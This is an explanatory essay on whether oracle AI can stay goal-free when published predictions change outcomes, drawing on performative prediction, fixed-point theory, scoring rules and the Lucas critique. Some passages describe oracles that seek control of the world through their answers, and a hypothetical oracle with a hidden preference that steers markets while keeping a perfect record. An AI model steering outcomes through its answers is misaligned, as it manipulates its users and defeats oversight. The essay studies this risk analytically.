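# Can an oracle stay goal-free when acting on its answers changes the world it predicts?

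## What is a goal-free oracle, and how can its answers change what it predicts?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions about the world and takes no other action. People read its answers and decide what to do. Some researchers favour oracles because they might let people use a very capable AI without giving it the means to act.

People consult an oracle to act on its answers, and their actions help determine whether those answers turn out right. A forecast of rising share prices, for example, can set off the buying that raises them. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction "performative" if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. Economists and philosophers encountered the problem much earlier. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces it back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who denied in 1928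 that a public forecast of social events could be correct.

### The proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to the *Oracle AI* reference page on the online forum LessWrong. He argued for the idea in an early mailing-list post, *Re: Passive AI*. He granted that an unwise user might ask an oracle dangerous questions, but supposed that the same user would otherwise have built an unsafe, world-transforming AI directly. A wise user could first ask the oracle how to make the later steps safer.

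Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, reviewed methods for controlling an oracle and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Restricting what a system may do does not determine what it is trying to achieve. The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* traces the appeal of oracles partly to how answering a question feels to people. They don't notice the mental work involved, and it doesn't feel like wanting anything, so it seems possible to answer without pursuing any goal. But in a machine, something must still drive the search for an answer, and something must make it answer at all. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, expected most oracles to be motivated to gain more control over the world through the content of their answers.

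In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a newer version of the proposal, a "Scientist AI" designed to have no goals. It has two parts: a world model, which generates causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, room to act and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these would remove most of the risk of losing control. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to fit the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but it would if its designer artificially gave one class twice the weight of another.

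Older oracle designs mainly limit what the system can do. The Scientist AI is also meant to have no goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call such a predictor "disinterested". A disinterested, or goal-free, predictor has no stake in which outcome occurs, so it does not choose answers for their effects. They hope to achieve this through consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of releasing its predictions. A scaffold, an ordinary program around the predictor that people can inspect, chooses which answer to release, if any.

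The term "goal-free" describes the predictor, not necessarily the systems people build with it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could create an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next and carrying out each answer.

### Accurate, disinterested, beneficial

Calling an oracle "safe" can mean that its answers are still accurate after people have read them, that it has no stake in the outcome, or that its answers have good effects. An oracle can easily meet some of these conditions and fail others, as two hospital examples show in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2026).

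Many hospitals use a statistical model to estimate which patients will soon be readmitted after discharge. If a high score prompts staff to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, the forecast fails even though the patient benefits. Another model might estimate a patient's chance of dying. If a high score leads doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care and the patient dies, the forecast comes true, perhaps because of that decision. Neither model has any preference about patients' health, yet the response to each forecast can change the outcome. Judging the models only by whether their forecasts matched outcomes would favour the one that may have contributed to a death over the one that helped its patient.

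A system can also be accurate and have a stake. In a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted. If training somehow left this oracle with a preference for falling prices, it could predict a fall every time and keep a perfect record. A goal-free oracle might have given the same answer on any one of those days, so a single correct forecast can't show whether a system has a stake.

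A predictor with no stake in the outcome can still cause harm, so Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 safety argument to hidden goals in the predictor itself. The argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or harm by people who misuse an honest predictor.

Researchers disagree about how much an oracle's influence matters in itself. Hudson and Treutlein want an oracle that ignores the consequences of its prediction when choosing what to predict. Heitzig regards influence as the whole purpose of asking and sees the danger in the oracle's discretion, because when several answers would each remain accurate after publication, a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule picks among them. There is a similar dispute over ordinary predictive models. Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes people who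 welcome a model's influence where it does good from people who would correct for it by modelling the public's response. Khosrowi is satisfied with neither approach, since the first makes the forecast less credible by letting values into it, and the second may give up real benefits.

### The reaction function and its fixed points

Let p be the probability that the oracle announces for some event, and let the reaction function f(p) give the event's true probability once people have heard p. If nobody responds to the announcement, f is flat, meaning that the event has the same probability whatever the oracle announces. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) instead defines f(p) as the probability that the forecaster believes the event would have if p were announced. The two definitions agree when the forecaster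 understands the audience perfectly.

A traffic forecast shows f sloping downwards. Suppose that a certain bridge jams on 90% of Friday evenings when there is no forecast. A radio station starts to announce the probability of a jam, and the higher the figure, the more drivers take another road. Say that the result is

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

If the station announces 0.9, which would have been correct without an announcement, the chance of a jam drops to 0.45. That forecast is self-defeating because publishing it makes it wrong. Announcing 0.45 would also be wrong, because fewer drivers would stay away and the chance would rise to 0.675. But if the station announces 0.6, enough drivers divert to make the chance exactly 0.6. A prediction p that is still correct after it is announced, so that f(p) = p, is called a fixed point or a self-consistent answer.

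With a rumour of a petrol shortage, f slopes the other way. Suppose the filling stations have plenty of fuel, and the chance that they run dry this week is 5% if people carry on as usual. People do so if they hear a forecast below 50%, but above 50% they rush to fill their tanks, and the chance jumps to 95%. A forecast of 95% is then self-fulfilling, because it is accurate only if people hear it and act on it. A forecast of 5% is also accurate, so this reaction function has two fixed points, one where the stations probably keep their fuel and one where they probably run dry.

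Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the forecast, and the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so those are the fixed points. Between them, the forecast is wrong. Announcing 0.3 produces a true chance of about 0.25, and announcing 0.7 produces about 0.72. If the newspaper repeatedly replaced its figure with the chance that figure produced, it would approach 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and 0.9 from any start above 0.6. Announcing exactly 0.6 is also self-consistent, but the slightest error moves the sequence away from it.

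A fixed point guarantees only that the forecast is accurate. A 90% chance of a bank run is bad even when the forecast is correct, and if 0.1 and 0.9 both satisfy f(p) = p, the equation gives no reason to announce one rather than the other.

### How an answer reaches the world

The function f doesn't specify who reacts. In the bridge example, thousands of drivers heard the radio, changed their beliefs about the evening's traffic and each chose a road for themselves. Because people differ in how bad a forecast must be before they change route, a crowd tends to respond gradually, with a slightly higher forecast turning away a few more cars.

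An answer can also work through one person's decision. Suppose the station sends its forecast only to the engineer who runs the bridge, and she decides to open an extra lane that evening. The drivers don't know the forecast, but the chance of a jam still changes. In this case f may jump. Suppose the engineer opens the lane whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more, and the chance of a jam is 0.2 with the lane open and 0.8 with it closed. Then any forecast of 0.5 or more makes the chance 0.2, and any lower forecast makes it 0.8, so no forecast she receives can be right. The follow-up call to one hospital patient is an influence of this kind.

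The engineer might instead adopt a standing rule that the lane opens whenever the forecast reaches 0.5. On any single evening she acts as before, but other people can now learn the rule and plan around it. Commuters who used to avoid the bridge on rainy Fridays may start to use it because they count on the extra lane. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same response in a hospital, where a patient who knows that a "high-risk" label brings more care might exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview. Past records of rain and jams, or of symptoms and readmissions, come from people who lived under a different rule, so they can mislead anyone who uses them to predict what will happen under the new one. The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, addresses this kind of influence, which acts through a standing rule that economists call a policy regime.

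A single forecast can affect what it predicts in all of these ways at once. A central bank's inflation forecast changes what shoppers and firms expect, may change the bank's next decision on interest rates, and may be an input to a rate-setting rule that investors have studied for years.

### Scoring a forecast that has no influence

Training or paying a forecaster for accuracy requires a formula that scores forecasts against outcomes. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives honest reporting the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

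The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the probability she announces does not affect whether it rains.

| Announced chance of rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
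|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column weights the two penalties by 0.7 and 0.3, the probabilities she actually believes. Her average penalty is lowest when she reports 0.7. Not every sensible-looking formula has this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, her average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest 0.7 and only 0.30 for a false claim of certainty, so the formula would reward her for exaggerating. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that, with its sign reversed, it is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

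A little algebra shows why honesty wins. If the true probability is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected Brier penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the error in the report, and it is zero when p equals q. The second measures how uncertain the event itself is, and it is 0.21 for a 70% chance of rain, 0.09 for a 90% chance, and zero for a certainty. A weather forecaster can't change the second term, so they can improve their score only by making the report more accurate. When people react to the forecast, f(p) replaces q in both terms, so the forecaster's choice of p affects how uncertain the event is as well as how accurate the report is.

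## Can a public prediction still come true once everyone has heard it?

Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later helped to found game theory, thought that a public prediction could not come true once everyone had heard it. In his 1928 book on business forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose*, he concluded that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics, even in principle (Antholz, 2006, *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*).

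### Morgenstern's endless chain

Morgenstern objected to economic forecasting partly because he thought economic samples were too small and too mixed to support statistical inference, according to Leonard (2010) in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*. Leonard adds that Morgenstern approached the subject from several angles and sometimes contradicted himself. Better data might answer the objection about samples, but his argument about reactions would hold even with perfect data. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". An astronomer can publish the date of an eclipse without affecting the moon, but a business forecast reaches the people whose behavior it describes.

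That line comes from *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), a history of the first American economic forecasters, which also describes Morgenstern's illustration. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing by train from Professor Moriarty, who is equally clever. If Holmes plans to go all the way to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which makes Dover safe again, and the reasoning never ends. Morgenstern thought that a forecaster and the public were in the same position, and that adding more people made the problem worse.

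The claim that economic forecasting is impossible shaped German economists' thinking for decades, Antholz writes, but the argument stayed almost entirely theoretical. The first journal article to compare official German growth forecasts with actual growth appeared only in 1967. Antholz does offer an early case that seemed to support Morgenstern. In February 1928 a Berlin research institute suggested that the business cycle might be calmer over the next few years, but the Great Depression followed. This is weak support for the argument about reactions, since nothing suggests that predicting calm helped cause the crash.

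The argument also has a logical gap. A forecaster who keeps correcting for the public's last reaction may never finish, but it doesn't follow that every forecast fails. On the bridge described earlier, a radio station that kept correcting its forecast this way would be wrong each time, even though a forecast of 0.6 would have been right from the start.

### The proofs of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls both closed this gap in 1954. Simon had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek, as Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

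Grunberg and Modigliani considered the market for an ordinary commodity. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, and a published forecast changes that expectation. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the model as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the resulting price, and R is another name for the reaction function. The model starts from a private prediction, which the forecaster makes but does not publish. The question is whether, if a correct private prediction exists, the forecaster can also find a correct public one, a P for which R(P) = P.

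They proved that such a P exists as long as R is continuous and bounded. R is continuous if a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome, and bounded if the outcome stays between some floor and some ceiling. Without a ceiling, the claim can fail. For example, if every forecast pushed the price to one dollar above the forecast, no forecast would be right.

The proof rests on a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, and for a single probability, a drawing can show it. On a square graph, the announced probability runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the two probabilities are equal. The reaction function f is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because no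 probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because none is above 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p.

In symbols, f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so if f is continuous, f(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to forecasts of many quantities, such as the prices of several goods or the probabilities of several outcomes.

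Simon asked whether a pollster can publish a correct forecast when voters respond to it. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Under a bandwagon effect, voters move towards whoever is ahead. If each point of forecast support above 50 adds half a point to the candidate's vote, the correct public forecast is 54%, because publishing it adds two points. Under an underdog effect of the same size, where voters move towards whoever is behind, the correct forecast is about 51.3%. Each forecast comes true when published, even though publishing it moves the result away from 52%.

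One objection to Simon is that votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share moves in steps and no real reaction function is strictly continuous. This hardly matters with a million voters, because if the steps in the function are small, some forecast will miss by no more than about one step. The objection has more force as a point about method, because mathematics alone can't establish a fact about voters. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a correct forecast if the electorate responds smoothly, but only observation can show whether it does. Pollsters had in any case already published forecasts that turned out to be right.

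Readers also mistook the theorem for a claim about trial and error. The philosopher Roger Buck thought it meant that a forecaster could succeed if the corrected forecasts settled on one value. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). Suppose drivers responded more strongly to the traffic forecast, so that f(p) = 1 − p. Announcing 0.9 would make the chance of a jam 0.1, announcing 0.1 would make it 0.9, and the corrections would alternate between the two forever. The correct forecast would still be 0.5, and a forecaster who knows f can solve for it before publishing anything.

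### Three correct forecasts of one bank run

A curve can cross the diagonal more than once. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, where a newspaper publishes the forecast, the curve starts at about 0.08, above the diagonal, crosses it at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and ends at about 0.95, below it. The slope at each crossing determines what happens to a small error. The table shows the effect of announcing a figure 0.02 too high.

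| Correct forecast | Slope of f there | Newspaper announces | Resulting chance of a run | Distance from the correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.109 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.624 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.912 | 0.012 |

Where the slope is less than 1, the error shrinks, so repeated revisions lead to 0.1 or 0.9. At 0.6 the slope is more than 1, so each revision moves the figure further from 0.6. For curves that slope downwards, the same rule applies to the slope's absolute value.

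A single forecast near 0.6 can be accurate even though 0.6 is unstable. Announcing 0.62 produces 0.624, a miss of less than half a percentage point, while an announcement of 0.12 misses by more than a full point. A newspaper that published one forecast and never revised it would have no reason to notice that 0.6 was the unstable value.

Oesterheld and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a single fixed point: whenever the forecast changes, the outcome changes by at most a fixed fraction of that amount, where the fraction is less than one. Two fixed points, say at 0.1 and 0.9, would break this condition, because the outcome would rise by 0.8 when the forecast rose by 0.8. The bridge meets the condition, since its outcome moves half as far as the forecast. The bank doesn't, so someone or something still has to choose among its three correct forecasts.

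### What the forecaster has to know

To calculate a fixed point, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including, as Palacio-Vera stresses, how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose only half the drivers trust the radio station, so the response is half as strong and f(p) = 0.9 − 0.25p. The correct forecast is then 0.72. If the station overrated its credibility and announced 0.6, there would be jams on 75% of evenings. If it announced 0.72 and everyone believed it, there would be jams on 54%. The correct forecast is different for every level of trust, and a wrong forecast may change how much people trust the next one.

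Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting were those of private prediction. They were right in one sense, since the theorem shows that publicity adds no logical barrier under their conditions, but publicity does add a good deal to what the forecaster must find out. Palacio-Vera notes that this is odd given the usual case for markets, which is that prices can settle without any central body having to gather so much information. Rothschild's 1964 extension of the model suggests what effect errors might have. It uses the "cobweb" model of farm prices, in which farmers plant according to the price they expect and the harvest then sets the actual price. If public forecasts are perfect and the market is suitably stable, the price swings die down and the market reaches equilibrium, but Palacio-Vera reports that it never does so when forecasts are imperfect.

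Palacio-Vera's own model is more favourable to forecasters in some settings. It assumes that people revise their expectations after each mistake, and it divides them into two types. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid the road they expect everyone else to take. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a sizeable share of a group are hermits, the group's behaviour settles at a stable point, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it.

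When almost everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling. A forecaster whom everyone believes can then publish a correct prediction even where no correct private prediction was possible. The main obstacle becomes credibility, which also gives the forecaster a kind of power. Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster who knew exactly how much people would believe a forecast could publish a false prediction while privately making a correct one.

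### When no correct forecast exists

The continuity condition fails for the bridge engineer from the earlier example, who opens an extra lane once the forecast reaches 0.5. In the drawing, her curve runs above the diagonal, then jumps below it without touching it. Rules like hers are common. Perdomo mentions schools where counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold.

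A correct public prediction can be impossible even without an obviously abrupt rule. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of general exchange, where people trade many goods under uncertainty and all the markets have to balance at once. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This is consistent with Brouwer's theorem, because ordinary assumptions about an economy don't guarantee the conditions the theorem needs. Grunberg and Modigliani had assumed a continuous response for one market, and Jordan's result is a reason not to assume the same when a forecaster with plenty of data addresses a whole economy.

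Holmes and Moriarty are in the engineer's position. Holmes gets off early if someone announces that he will go to Dover, and goes to Dover if someone announces that he will get off early. John von Neumann and Morgenstern returned to the pair in their 1944 book on game theory. Their solution was for each man to choose at random, with suitable odds, and randomness can also help a forecaster solve this problem.

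### Forecasting at random

Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find valid predictions efficiently, whatever the shape of the reaction function, if she may randomise and accepts calibration, a weaker standard than a fixed point. Calibration means, for example, that the event happens 70% of the time when she announces 70%. Perdomo uses a stricter version, multicalibration, which also requires the forecasts to be calibrated within groups, such as patients over 65.

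Formally, let p be the forecast, y the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not) and x whatever the forecaster knows about the case. A test is a function c(x, p) that gives some cases more weight than others. The forecaster passes if the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero for every test in a chosen collection. With just one test, which weights all cases equally, this requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome. Perdomo identifies that as the guarantee that Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani were after. Adding tests makes the standard harder to meet.

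The method uses algorithms that forecast one case at a time and learn from each outcome. Some of these algorithms guarantee that their errors cancel out in the long run, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A public that reacts to forecasts can't cause larger errors than such an opponent could, so the guarantee covers any reaction, smooth or not. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n forecasting rules the algorithm has used. For each new case, she picks one of them at random and announces its forecast. The remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many rounds make it about ten times smaller.

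One such algorithm, K29, which Vovk and colleagues devised in 2005, shows why a jump in the public's response does no harm. Before each forecast, it looks for a probability p at which the weighted total of its past errors is zero, giving most weight to errors from forecasts near p. The engineer's bridge jams more often than forecast when the figure is just under 0.5 and less often when it is 0.5 or more. The total therefore changes sign near 0.5, and the algorithm keeps announcing figures on either side of it. The drawing argument applies again, but the continuous curve is now the algorithm's own total, so the public's response can have jumps.

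The engineer might not be happy with this result. She receives a forecast of about 0.5 every evening, and jams do occur on about half of the evenings. But whether she opens the lane depends on which side of 0.5 the forecast happens to fall, so her decision amounts to tossing a coin.

Perdomo's result does not require the forecaster to know f in advance, but the forecaster has to publish many forecasts, including poor early ones, and watch how people react. That suits hospital readmissions far better than a financial crisis that happens once. The proof also assumes that people's reaction to forecasts stays the same and that forecasts affect only outcomes, not the information about each case. It therefore does not cover a patient who changes that information by exaggerating symptoms to get a "high-risk" label.

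### Perfect calibration that explains nothing

Even where these assumptions hold, a calibrated forecast may be worthless. Perdomo shows this with an event whose probability is p + 0.01 if the forecaster announces p up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 if she announces anything higher. Every forecast is therefore off by one percentage point. If she announces 0.500 or 0.501 at random with equal probability, the event happens 51% of the time after the lower figure and 49.1% of the time after the higher one. The average forecast and the average outcome are then both 50.05%.

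Someone who checked the two figures separately would notice the discrepancy. But as the forecaster moves the figures closer together, the error measured by every test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike gets closer to zero, so her record becomes practically perfect by that standard.

Her forecasts also contain no information. She announces about 50% every time, and the event happens about half the time, as unpredictably as a coin toss, so her forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes. Her average Brier penalty, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is about 0.25. No alternative would look better on the data she has collected, because Perdomo also proves that multicalibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events are performatively stable, meaning that they are the best fit to the data their own use produces.

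If the forecaster always announced 0 instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time and her average penalty would be 0.01. If she always announced 1, the event would happen 99% of the time and her penalty would be the same. Her calibrated forecasts earn almost the worst score possible in this example, and she could cut her penalty by a factor of 25 by changing what happens.

Perdomo's example is a problem for anyone who thinks accuracy is enough, whether they measure it by calibration or by average penalty. A calibrated oracle could tell its users nothing they didn't already know. An oracle that minimised its average penalty would give informative answers, but by pushing the event towards near-certainty. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes actively. That may be reasonable for a hospital that has decided which outcomes it wants, but a goal-free oracle is supposed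 never to choose an answer for its effects. The penalty also gives the oracle no sensible direction to steer in. If the event were a bank failure, announcing certain failure and announcing certain survival would earn the same score.

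## Why do models that forecast well fail as guides to policy?

A forecaster who wants a published forecast to stay correct has to know how people will react to it, and the obvious way to learn that is to study their past behaviour. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that past behaviour can mislead once a government changes the policy rule it follows, even if a model fitted to that behaviour has forecast well for years. He built on a theory of expectations that the economist John Muth published in 1961.

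### Muth's rational expectations

Early versions of the cobweb model of farm prices assumed that farmers expect this year's price to match last year's. Suppose that whenever farmers expect a price $10 above normal, they plant so much that the price ends up $5 below normal. They would then expect high prices in years when prices turned out low. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, doubted that such a pattern could last, because anyone who noticed it could profit by running a farm differently or selling farmers a better forecast.

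Muth proposed that people's expectations, which he called "rational", agree on average with the predictions of the relevant economic theory. In the example, farmers would expect the normal price, because no other expectation comes true on average. Rational expectations are therefore a kind of fixed point, where the price people expect is the price that results from their expecting it. He did not claim that farmers solve equations, predict perfectly or agree with one another. As evidence for his proposal, he cited studies in which an industry's average expectation was more accurate than simple extrapolation, although individual firms' expectations differed considerably.

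Muth also thought that public predictions of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani had studied would have no substantial effect on the economy unless they rested on inside information. If farmers already expect the normal price, an economist who announces it gives them no reason to plant differently. The exception matters for oracles because people would consult a very capable one to learn what they didn't already know.

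Economists took little notice of the paper for about a decade, according to the history-of-economics website HET. The paper also contains a brief warning about "reduced form" predictors. A reduced form is a statistical relation fitted to past data without separating people's behaviour from the policies they lived under. For example, a line fitted to past incomes and spending shows how the two moved together under the policies of the time, but not how much of that pattern would hold under a different policy.

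### Lucas's argument

Lucas described the standard forecasting model with one equation:

y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ, ε<sub>t</sub>).

Here y is the state of the economy, x stands for outside forces, including policies such as tax rates, and ε is random shocks. The economist chooses the formula F and uses past data to estimate θ, a list of numbers such as the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. To compare two policies, the economist keeps θ fixed, puts each policy's future path of x into the equation, and compares the results.

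These models fail as guides to policy because θ contains people's decision rules, such as how much a family saves or when a firm buys machinery. Sensible decision rules depend on what people expect, including what they expect the government to do. Once people understand a new policy regime, their expectations change, which changes their decision rules and therefore θ. An economist who holds θ fixed assumes that people's view of policy stays the same when policy changes. Better statistics can't fix this, because even an exact estimate of θ under the old regime may be wrong under the new one.

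### Why the forecasters still did well

Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of the large economic models and expected them to improve. But he objected that economists took this success as evidence that the models could also simulate the effects of policies. That inference is reasonable under the standard theory, because an accurate F and θ would serve both purposes. But the forecasters' habits suggested that θ was not fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, although more data should have sharpened their estimates, and they kept re-estimating their equations. When an equation's recent predictions had been too high, they lowered its constant term by the average error. This adjustment helped users of the Wharton model, a large model of the American economy, issue forecasts that beat those computed from its published equations.

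These habits make sense if θ drifts. Lucas borrowed a model from the economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which θ takes a small random step each period:

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> + η<sub>t+1</sub>.

A forecaster in this situation should give most weight to recent data and correct for the latest errors. That works well for the next quarter, when θ has had little time to move, but over a longer period the steps add up. If each quarter's step has a variance of 0.01, the variance of θ's total change is 0.4 after ten years and keeps growing without limit. A model can therefore forecast accurately in the short term and still give no usable estimate of a policy's long-run effects.

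Lucas suspected that part of the drift came from people adapting to changes in policy. People usually adapt slowly, so a forecaster who keeps refitting the model can follow the change. But refitting only helps after people have begun to adapt, while a government choosing between policies needs to know beforehand how people will respond. People also sometimes adapt suddenly. For example, an income-tax surcharge announced as temporary immediately raises the share of after-tax income that people spend, because they cut their spending by less than the amount of the tax.

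### What people do with an extra 100

In the first of his three examples, Lucas used Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share of their "permanent" income, roughly the steady income they expect over the long run. Actual income also has a transitory part, such as a bonus or a drop in pay during a bad month.

Suppose people spend 0.9 of permanent income, and the permanent and transitory parts vary equally in the data. An economist who sees only total income and spending would fit a line with the slope

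0.9 × Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(transitory)) = 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45.

This line forecasts well. When someone's income rises by 100 under ordinary circumstances, half of the rise is permanent on average, so spending rises by 45. But the model also wrongly predicts a 45 rise in spending for any government transfer of 100.

| Rise in income of 100 | Model's prediction of extra spending | Actual extra spending |
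|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rise, as in the past data | 45 | 45 on average |
| Permanent yearly transfer, known in advance | 45 a year | 90 a year |
| One-off transfer | 45 | 4.5 |

The last figure assumes that people discount the future at about 5% a year, so this year's income makes up 5% of permanent income. A one-off transfer of 100 then raises permanent income by 5 and spending by 4.5. The prediction is half the true figure for the permanent transfer and ten times the true figure for the one-off transfer.

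Policy can also change the slope. Suppose the government starts randomly paying and taxing people, in amounts that average zero and have the same variance as existing transitory income. The transitory variance doubles, and the slope falls to 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. People still spend 0.9 of permanent income, but a rise in income is now a weaker sign that permanent income has risen.

Lucas used a more refined equation, in which people estimate their permanent income from past and current income. Suppose they forecast future income by putting half the weight on this year's income, a quarter on last year's, and so on. For a permanent transfer of 100, the fitted equation then predicts extra spending of about 47 in the first year, 69 in the second and 79 in the third, slowly approaching 90. People who knew about the transfer in advance would spend an extra 90 from the start. The error fades in this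 case, but Lucas showed that if the transfer grows at a steady rate, the forecast can stay wrong by a constant proportion forever.

### Tax credits and inflation

An investment tax credit lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bill. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson assumed that firms treat every tax change as permanent when they estimated the effects of such credits. But a credit meant to fight a recession is supposed to be temporary, so that firms hurry to buy equipment before it ends. Firms also gain from a temporary credit because a machine bought at a discount is worth its full price again once the credit ends.

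Lucas calculated that, with a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, introducing a frequent but short-lived credit would raise the amount of capital firms want by about seven times as much as the permanent-credit assumption implied. The ratio was about 4.5 for a credit that was typically off for five years and on for one. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms needed time to adjust. The standard method understates the effect of a temporary policy here but overstated it in the transfer example, so economists couldn't fix their forecasts by scaling the predicted effects of all temporary policies in the same direction.

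The last example is the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, a seller sees the price of her own goods rise before she knows whether all prices are rising. She takes part of the increase as a sign of stronger demand for her goods and produces more. Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, and output rises half a percent above normal for each point of inflation above what people expected. In the data, 4% inflation will go with output 1% above normal. But if the government aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls the belief that governments could exploit this relation a classic example of the error.

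### Rules that people know about

Lucas thought economists could still forecast the effects of policy. He proposed writing θ as θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule, and estimating how people's decisions vary with that rule. This is feasible when a government changes its rule openly, because citizens and economists then share a view of what policy will be. If the government makes a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the pattern only gradually, and economists can't predict how people's behaviour will shift. Lucas wrote that policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

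He allowed that a person or committee free to use their judgement might run the economy better than any fixed rule would. But he argued that economists could not establish this from data, because they can scientifically compare only the consequences of different rules.

### The model builders' replies

Lucas credited much of his argument to earlier economists, including Muth, Friedman, Frank Knight, Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces the argument to Ragnar Frisch, who complained in 1938 that Tinbergen's equations were not "autonomous", meaning that a change in one might disturb the others. Marschak also knew of the problem but thought few policy changes would alter the structure of the economy.

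The economists whose models Lucas attacked mostly took the same position. In *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues report that Franco Modigliani, who had helped prove in 1954 that correct public forecasts can exist, had "no objection of principle" to the idea that people respond to policy changes, but objected to how Lucas and his allies applied it. Edmond Malinvaud thought that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly, and that Lucas's small examples showed only a possibility. Lawrence Klein, a leading builder of large models, blamed the inflation of the 1970s mainly on food and oil prices. He also proposed surveying people about their expectations instead of assuming those expectations were rational.

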